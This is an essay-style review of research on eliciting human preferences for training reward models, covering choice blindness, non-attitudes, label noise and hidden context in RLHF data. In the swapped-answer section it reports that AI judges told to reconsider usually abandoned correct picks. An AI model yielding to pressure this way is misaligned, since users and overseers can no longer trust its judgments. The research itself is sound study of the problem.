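A complete recording could in principle give U_c for every c. Developers could let the simulated woman reflect alone or with friends, for a week or a century, and hear the arguments in any order. They could also restart her from the same moment each time, so that no question influenced the next. Nobody can do this with a real person, so here unlimited bandwidth would provide something new. But it would provide one answer for each way of reflecting, and somebody would still have to decide which answer to use.

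A simulated gambler, for example, might give different answers depending on what she hears first. If she first hears about the money pump, she may lower her price for the long shot to stop losing money. If she first hears that the two bets pay the same on average over many plays, she may decide that her mistake was choosing cautiously.

Ku objects that a simulated person keeps their biases, and might become set in their moral blind spots or gradually turn into someone else. Ku would prefer to extract only the correct steps of a person's reasoning, judged by the standards that person appeals to when reflecting. That would avoid some bad outcomes, but someone would still have to decide which steps are correct, which again requires separating values from errors. Another commenter doubts that people's basic standards determine their moral views at all, and thinks competition for status has a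 large influence on those views.

Letting the woman choose her own way of reflecting doesn't solve the problem, since developers would still have to decide how to ask her. This regress is harmless if every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same answer. Christiano hoped that reflection would converge adequately if it went on long enough, and on many questions it probably would. For example, a fair process seems unlikely to persuade most people to want their children to suffer. A developer could try several ways of reflecting and let the system act with confidence only where they lead to the same answer.

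People still have to judge which ways are reasonable, but they may find it easier to agree on that than on the values themselves, much as people who disagree about a verdict can accept the rules of a trial. Where the results conflict, a commenter on Christiano's post on goal inference suggests that the system should protect the person's ability to decide for herself, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. That seems a sensible default, although a gambler would still have to decide by choosing or by naming a price.

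## People who defend a choice they did not make

Asking annotators to explain their picks helps with value specification only if the reasons they write down are the real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported evidence that people often don't know why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts how they showed people four identical pairs of stockings, and people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. People explained their choices by differences they thought they had seen between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

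That pattern is visible only across the group, since any one person might have had another reason for taking the rightmost pair. Researchers later borrowed a technique from stage magic to catch individuals giving reasons that can't be right.

### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified afterwards are included. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

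Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair of faces. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces were quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described their original choice, praising a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted a swap like this.

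The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), people tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked people to sample their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

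### Swapped opinions

Someone who believes preferences are stored in the mind could reasonably expect moral opinions to be harder to swap than judgments about which of two strangers is prettier, which few people care much about. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. A slip of paper then peeled off the form unseen, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

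When participants read these answers aloud and explained them, they noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed controversies at the time. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They noticed more often when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of reversals where they had marked the very end of the scale.

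Hall and colleagues see two possible explanations for this and find both unattractive. If an opinion is real only when its owner notices a reversal, then about half of Swedes have no real opinions on the most prominent moral issues of the day. If the scale failed to record people's true opinions, it is odd that they defended the reversed answers so convincingly. A third explanation is that people construct their preferences as they answer. Someone who worries about both privacy and terrorism can argue for either side, and the form may affect which side she argues for.

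### Whether the swap lasts

A false belief about a past choice can also affect the next one. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces, had a few of their choices secretly swapped for the face they had rejected, and then chose between the same pairs again. Without a swap, they picked the same face 93% of the time. After a swap, they picked their original choice again only 57% of the time, or 44% if they had not noticed the swap.

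The 57% is the safer figure, because people with weak preferences may be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. It also largely avoids Chen and Risen's objection to older studies of choice and liking, since the experimenters decided at random which choices to swap. A second experiment tested whether people just came to like a face more after looking at it for longer. Participants who held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, repeated their first choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap.

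The 93% suggests that people had, or quickly formed, a fairly stable preference. Yet a false report of what they had chosen changed many of their later choices. The preference elicited from a person therefore seems to depend partly on what she believes she chose last time.

Evidence on politics is more mixed. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run before the 2010 Swedish election. The researchers altered people's survey answers so that their total score favoured the coalition they opposed. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of participants endorsed the false total. On a 100 mm line from one coalition to the other, their voting intention moved about 16 mm towards the false score, compared with under 2 mm in a group whose answers the researchers had not altered.

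*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Argentina. Its 56 participants also missed most of the altered answers, but nobody who initially supported a presidential candidate switched. An online version with about 3,000 people found no significant change in voting intentions either. Participants in the first experiment mostly said that they could never vote for the other party, or that the survey had missed what mattered to them politically. People may construct an opinion on petrol taxes much more readily than they change which party they support.

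### Annotators and swapped AI answers

Wu applied the method to the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public data set of human judgments collected by Anthropic. After each of 10 comparisons, a page showed only one answer, labeled as the one they had picked, and asked them why it was better. On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or let pass the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected.

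One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the "morning star". An annotator picked the answer about the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet. The annotator praised this answer's "specific and accurate information" and cited its claim that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

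That annotator had clearly read the wrong answer and found something to like in it. But this was not the most common response to a swap:

| What the annotator wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had picked | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had originally picked | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to fit either in particular | 35.5% |

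More of the specific reasons annotators gave fit the answer they had originally picked than the one swapped in for it. One annotator praised the further details about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original answer contained. Annotators who gave such reasons may have remembered what they liked and barely read the page. AI models sorted the explanations, with some manual checking, so the shares are approximate.

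The 91% result suggests that annotators would rarely catch an error in how their choice was recorded, and that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a label is right. It does not mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because annotators had already clicked on their preferred answer before the swap, and nobody tampers with that click in ordinary annotation. Recording errors do happen, though. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, where correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the data set's release.

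This is one researcher's study of 50 people, who judged short, unfamiliar texts and had no stake in the answers. Professional annotators can often see both responses throughout and usually don't have to write reasons, which could make a swap either easier or harder to catch. The very low detection rate is consistent with the face experiment, but the rate in commercial annotation could be quite different.

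Wu also told fifteen AI judges, all older than the leading models of late 2026, that they had picked the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some did so much less reliably when their earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation. When a user instead stated the model's pick correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

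### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much damage wrong labels could do, Wu reversed a share of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two reward models on the result. One had 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the other had 2 billion. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, on test pairs with their original labels. Reversing about 16% of the training labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one.

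Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain the difference. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits them perfectly would give A a score higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, the share favouring A becomes

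0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%,

and the gap shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. It has more than halved, but A still has the higher score, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. Only at 50% does the gap vanish.

A smaller gap may be harmless. If every gap shrank in proportion, the reward model would still rank answers in the same order, and developers could rescale its scores. So Wu also tested how well the models chose between answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the selection. The improvement over a random answer shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%.

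The reward models' scores did not reveal this. Even the model trained with half its labels reversed scored its selected answer higher when it had more answers to select from. That is bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first two. The same model had also learned to score longer answers higher, so its scores were not random.

Wrong labels did far more damage on pairs of answers with similar scores. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the widest score gaps left the signal largely intact, while choosing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it in both models. This is worrying because annotators are presumably least sure of their picks when the scores are close.

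But the test is probably harsher than real annotation. It reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the opposite of what people preferred. Annotators who can't decide would probably favour each answer about half the time, so their labels would be uninformative but not consistently wrong. It is also unclear how many real labels are wrong. Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time, but people can disagree because they want different things. Asking the same annotators about the same pair twice would have tested more directly whether their labels were stable.

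### Noticing without saying so

People can fail to report a swap for reasons that have little to do with whether they had a preference. They may have forgotten which answer they preferred, or they may trust a page's record of what they picked, especially when they can't look back. They may also notice the swap and say nothing.

Forgetting does not seem to fully explain choice blindness. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic faces looked, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers later revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating only 3% of the time. The altered rating had rarely replaced the original in memory, which makes the lasting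 effect in the experiment on repeated choices look less general.

The best evidence that people notice swaps without mentioning them comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In two computer experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs and 23 chose between faces. Each person had eight choices swapped while a camera measured the size of their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps in the first experiment and 60% in the second, far more than in the original card trick. Afterwards, the researchers revealed that there had been swaps and asked people to pick out the affected pairs. Judging by their answers, people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they never mentioned.

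Many of them kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never objected, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. One participant visibly reacted to the first two swaps, then explained the choices anyway. The same thing may have happened in Wu's study, where nine annotators who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

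The rate of silent noticing varied widely. People later identified 83% of the photograph swaps they had not mentioned but only 29% of such face swaps, and some of these identifications may have been guesses. Grassi and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over fully to card tricks, where participants would have to doubt their own memory or accuse the experimenter. Still, in both experiments, people's pupils widened in response to swaps, including those they did not mention.

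Johansson and colleagues had earlier taken pupil measurements as strong evidence that people who did not report a swap were unaware of it. In the unpublished work they cited, pupils widened only when people reported a swap. According to Grassi and colleagues, the same group reported in 2023 that pupils also widened for unreported swaps, but attributed this to mental effort. Given the later memory test, the more likely explanation for at least some of these cases is that people noticed the swap and did not say so.

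Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because annotation platforms record only the label, so an error that an annotator notices but doesn't report stays in the data. That is true of current platforms, but it is also the best argument here for a wider channel, since a sensor might detect an annotator's surprise at a wrong label even if she would never mention it.

The signal is weak, however. Using pupil size alone, Grassi and colleagues could tell swapped trials from normal ones 66% of the time with photographs and 61% with faces. If the errors are equally common in both directions, that is between 0.03 and 0.07 bits per trial. Suppose 5% of an annotator's recorded picks are wrong and a sensor is right 65% of the time. Of the picks it flags, the share that are really wrong would be

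(0.05 × 0.65) / (0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.35) ≈ 9%.

The other 91% would be false alarms. A better sensor would reduce them, but asking people how confident they are might too. In the online experiment in Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues found that people felt less confident about altered answers even when they did not ask to change them. The researchers had moved those answers close to the middle of the scale, which may account for some of the lower confidence.

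Even a perfect sensor of this kind would detect only a mismatch between the answer the annotator remembers picking and the one on the screen. That would help developers correct misclicks. But an annotator who had picked by tossing a coin would be just as surprised to see the other answer, so her surprise would not show that she preferred the one she picked.

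## Annotators who rate the same text differently

Choice-blindness experiments mislead people about what they picked. A simpler check is to have someone rate the same text more than once and compare the scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for such repeated ratings in two public data sets. In one case, a user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same annotator scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

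If she had a stored preference, these scores are noisy reports of it, and their average, 53, is the best estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues think she probably had no preference about the greeting, in which case the average doesn't measure one.

### Voters who answered at random

The concept of a non-attitude goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which compared Americans' answers to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they looked almost random.

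People also change their minds, so Converse needed a way to tell real changes from random ones. He supposed that everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random. If 40 out of 100 people have fixed opinions and the other 60 in effect toss a coin, about 30 of the coin-tossers will switch sides between the first and second interviews. The other 70 or so people will give the same answer twice, about 30 of them by chance. In the third interview, those who switched should repeat their second answer only half the time, because they are still tossing coins. If they had really changed their minds, most of them would stick to their new view.

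This model predicted the third round of answers almost perfectly for a question about the government's role in electric power and housing. It fitted the other questions less closely, which suggests that some people did change their minds. According to the profile *Philip Converse*, Converse named these unstable answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four kinds, because developers should treat each differently:

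| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A misread text, a misunderstood scale, or different readings of a word like "helpful" | Fix the task or screen annotators |
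| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may still be unsettled | Train on it |

They propose four tests, all of which a genuine preference should pass. Repeating an item later should expose non-attitudes, and rewording it should expose constructed preferences. Changing the order of the items can reveal annotators who are taking shortcuts or judging everything against what they saw first. The fourth test compares an annotator's answers to different items about the same value, such as privacy, to see whether she takes a coherent position.

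But passing a single test is weak evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues generally count two ratings as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Someone who moved the slider at random would pass about 28% of the time (1 − 0.85²). An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass every test, even if the developers wanted to know whether a reply was comforting.

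Failing the repeat test also does not show which kind of answer an annotator gave. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose 70% of a woman's thoughts about a reply are favourable, and each time she judges it by the first thought that comes to mind. Two of her verdicts will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. One repetition can barely distinguish them, even though her verdicts, unlike the coin tosses, contain some information about what she values.

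### Identical replies in PRISM

The greeting comes from PRISM, a data set of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants rate each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated very similar material. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The replies were identical in 65 of the 136, and in 44 they also came from the same model. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand:

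| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One constructed preference concerned a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model. The annotator rated it 87 and 54 on two occasions, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one and evasive on the other. In one artefact, the model had just repeated the user's question, and the annotator rated this 1 and 47. She probably hadn't read it properly when she gave it 47.

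All 44 cases failed the same repetition test, so the researchers had to sort them into four kinds by judging their content. They called an answer a non-attitude mainly when they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores, as with greetings. The pattern in the table is therefore partly a product of the method. They also chose the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the table doesn't show that 57% of all ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge both points. For value specification, it also matters that only four cases involved ethics or politics, and none of those was a non-attitude.

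Some of the 44 may be artefacts of the task rather than ratings from different times. After the first round of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and the model could produce the same reply twice. In one case, an annotator gave 100 and 50 to a reply to a thank-you message that mentioned "tips on better investing your money". The same words are unlikely to have appeared in two separate conversations. Someone who sees two identical replies may think she is supposed to prefer one, or she may rate one and ignore the other slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which would make sense if the slider started in the middle.

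The greeting must have appeared on at least two screens, since no screen showed more than two replies from one model. The replies next to it may have differed between screens, and a plain greeting could look poor beside a warmer one and good beside a refusal.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure can't come from the 683 pairs, because only about 27% of the annotators who rated them had any conflict. It seems to come from about 44,000 pairs that the researchers matched by prompt. Participants often rated four models' replies to one prompt, so many of those pairs are probably different replies, which an annotator can score differently without being inconsistent.

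### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second data set, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), can be used to test whether people rate a request the same way when it is reworded. In it, 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI assistant answered them helpfully. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of texts to find seven pairs of similar prompts, and judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. On these three pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

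| Subject of the pair | Within 15 points | More than 30 apart | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 89% | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 63% | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 58% | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

The Goldman Sachs questions are so harmless that almost anyone would rate them the same way. Without them, the share of consistent ratings falls from 71% to 61%.

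The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. The two reactor prompts could be such versions, written to differ in harm. One asks how to increase a reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The annotator's ratings of 100 and 0 are hard to defend, but the group as a whole rated the first prompt 15 points higher than the second and may have seen a real difference.

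The security pair is better evidence of construction. Its two versions have almost the same average rating, yet more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, some upwards and some downwards. Some may have had a reason for the change, since one version says "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". The changes cancelled out, so they matter little to a developer who only wants the group's average, but they matter more to one who wants to know what each annotator thought.

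In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, and in 8% of cases annotators rated the worse one more than 15 points lower. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret reversals like this as non-attitudes, though they can't rule out confusion about the scale. Confusion seems more likely, since almost everyone has an opinion about cruelty to animals.

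### Were the annotators just not paying attention?

Careless annotators would also produce conflicting scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the conflicts persist among people who passed attention checks and depend on the wording and type of content. Li and colleagues had excluded 8 of their 108 participants for failing at least one of three checks. The remaining 100 gave clearly harmful test prompts an average score of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7.

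Three checks can't reliably catch occasional lapses in a task that typically took over an hour. Someone who stopped reading on one prompt in ten would still have a 73% chance of passing all three, and 19% of pairs would include at least one careless rating from them.

The Goldman Sachs pair is a better answer to the objection. If lapses led to random ratings, they should cause more large gaps on that pair than on the security pair, because a random rating is more than 30 points from 6 about 64% of the time, but more than 30 points from 50 only about 40% of the time. Large gaps were over four times as common on the security pair, so random lapses can't explain most of those gaps. Skimming might, since a question about a banker's degree is easier to understand from a skim than a technical request is.

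### Could a better noise model handle it?

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that developers could handle these problems with richer statistical models, such as ones that allow annotators to differ in reliability. One of their replies is that an answer with no information about values needs different treatment from an answer that depends on the wording. This seems right, because collecting more answers averages out random picks but not the effect of wording that all the annotators saw.

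Li and colleagues' other reply is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. They gave each annotator an inconsistency score and found that the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five annotators and reported that removing the less consistent people flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix suggests a lower figure. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts together. They also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily.

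A bigger problem is that the inconsistency score is calculated from different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than from repeated or reworded prompts. It is the variance of an annotator's ratings within the theme divided by the variance expected from random sets of her ratings. Suppose five privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. Another rates them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, a variance of 50. If the random sets have a variance of 800 for both, their scores are 1 and 0.06. The first annotator counts as far less consistent, but she may just be distinguishing between prompts that differ in harm. The result therefore doesn't show that unstable opinions make people more lenient.

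### What a wider channel could do for each kind of answer

Higher-bandwidth access would make measurements of genuine preferences less noisy, as the bandwidth claim predicts. But many of these preferences presumably appear in the 547 similar pairs in PRISM that people rated consistently, where a slider already worked fairly well.

Higher-bandwidth access could help more with measurement artefacts, because the annotator may have an opinion that her rating doesn't reflect. An eye tracker could show that she never read the reply she rated 47. A sufficiently detailed brain recording might show that she took "helpful" to mean "informative", although the developers could also ask her.

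When an annotator constructs a preference, a recording might show which consideration stood out to her. For example, she could have noticed the balance of the reply about Kanye West the first time and its evasiveness the second. Knowing this would help explain her ratings of 87 and 54, and perhaps predict her next one. The developers would still have to decide how much evasiveness should count against balance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators to rate each quality separately, which would supply some of the same information without a sensor.

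A sensor might also detect that someone has no opinion, for instance if her brain responds the same way to both replies she is comparing. That would be useful because her click looks the same as one from someone who has a preference. A simpler method is to let her answer "don't know". Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which answers shifted dramatically once people had that option.

Ghafouri and colleagues write that their tests "cannot recover missing preferences" and that developers should leave out answers that reflect non-attitudes. A brain scanner could not recover those preferences either. If developers need an answer anyway, they could give the annotator time and information to form an opinion, but what they told her and how they asked would help shape that opinion.

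## Training reward models when the question shapes the answer

Suppose 80% of annotators pick response A when choosing between A and B, but only 30% price A higher when they say how much they would pay for each. A developer who treats the higher-priced response as the one chosen can fit the Bradley–Terry model to the choices, the prices or any mixture. If p is the share of answers that favour A, A's fitted score minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)).

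| Training data | Share favouring A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 80% | +1.39 |
| Prices only | 30% | −0.85 |
| Half choices, half prices | 55% | +0.20 |
| 80% choices, 20% prices | 70% | +0.85 |

A is ahead of B whenever choices make up more than 40% of the data. When the data is half choices and half prices, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 with 100 answers and 0.02 with 10,000, so the larger data set puts A clearly ahead. With 30% choices and 70% prices, a data set of that size would put B ahead by 0.20, just as precisely. Reading every answer perfectly from the annotators' brains would change neither result.

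### Context that the reward model never receives

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study a more general version of this problem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income, the day of the week or the criterion she applied. The elicitation procedure becomes hidden context when developers combine answers without recording how they asked for them.

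A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs provably ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option. With only two options, the ranking is decided by majority vote.

A majority vote can favor the option with the lower average value. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a slight nuisance. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so showing it does more good than harm. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score responses higher when they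 leave it out. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it gets.

Hidden context does this damage when it favours some options over others, as pricing favours long shots, but not when it adds the same kind of random noise to every option. Averaging is also easier to justify across incomes than across procedures. The average value across rich and poor users is at least a sensible target, but it is hard to see why averaging a woman's choice with the price she gives should yield what she wants.

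Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data set that Wu used to study swapped answers. In half the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

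| Training data and method | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both halves, cautious distributional model | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something other than the text affected people's judgments. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined. Developers could therefore discover that they had mixed two criteria even if nobody had kept a record.

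To be cautious, the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each range, so an answer ranked low if either criterion counted heavily against it. A low harmlessness score can therefore come close to ruling out an answer, which is sensible for jailbreaks. In the example of A and B, however, the method could show that people's choices conflict with their prices, but not which to trust.

### Getting people to answer as the algorithm assumes

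Most researchers try to make the preference model fit the way people answer, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the way people answer to fit the model. Their participants compared short paths through a delivery game in which players lose a point for each move, gain a point for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination.

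The usual assumption in RLHF is that people prefer the path with the higher partial return, meaning the total points collected along it. A rival model assumes that they prefer the path with less regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible play:

regret = V(start) − (points collected + V(end)),

where V is the most points a player could still earn from a given position. (This version of the formula holds when moves have predictable results.)

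Suppose the destination is five moves away, so V(start) is 50 − 5 = 45. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. The other goes three moves towards the destination.

| Path | Points collected | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for two coins | −1 | 42 | 4 |
| Straight towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 0 |

With the logistic formula, the partial-return model predicts that a person will pick the detour 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that she will pick the straight path 98% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model can therefore learn false values. For example, if it assumes partial return and people keep choosing the straight path, it may infer that coins lose points.

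Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the point values, then tried three ways of influencing their answers. In one experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret, but participants weren't told to use it. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised judging paths by it. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

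The researchers then trained reward models on the answers, without giving the models the true point values. They measured how often the learned values led to near-optimal play, which they defined as getting at least 90% of the way from random play to perfect play.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People in the group | Did answers move towards the target? | Learned values, compared with the control group |
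|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Showed the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
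| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Training people towards partial return moved their answers in the intended direction but made the learned values worse. The researchers conclude that all the training helped, but this result is an exception. They attribute it to rewards being hard to identify from partial return, since several sets of point values can fit the same answers. Getting people to answer the way the algorithm assumes is therefore not enough if those answers are uninformative.

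A follow-up showed how hard it is to predict the effect of a new wording. The researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. They asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would give more weight to where each path happened to end. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which is based on the quality of the decision and not on luck.

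The groups were small, and the researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and judged the learned values from graphs, without a statistical test. The more important limit is that participants had values to report because the researchers had just taught them the points. The bandwidth claim is right in that situation, because a device that could read the point values from their memories would have made the choice of question unnecessary. Nobody has taught annotators how many points candour is worth in a reply to a bereaved user, so training them to judge such replies in a particular way might create the values it was meant to bring out. Researchers would also have no true values to check the result against.

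### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) is the best-known early comparison of ways to collect feedback on language models' responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual responses, and separately had people pick the better of two responses or call them equal. When they turned the ratings into rankings, the two methods gave the same result for only 41% of 500 pairs.

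Most of the disagreement between ratings and rankings was milder than a reversal of preference. In 45% of pairs, one procedure produced a tie and the other a winner. The two produced opposite winners in 14%. People also disagreed when they all used the same procedure. One annotator's ranking matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. Ratings and rankings matched 63.1% of the time under the same scoring, so the procedures disagreed with each other no more than people using the same procedure did.

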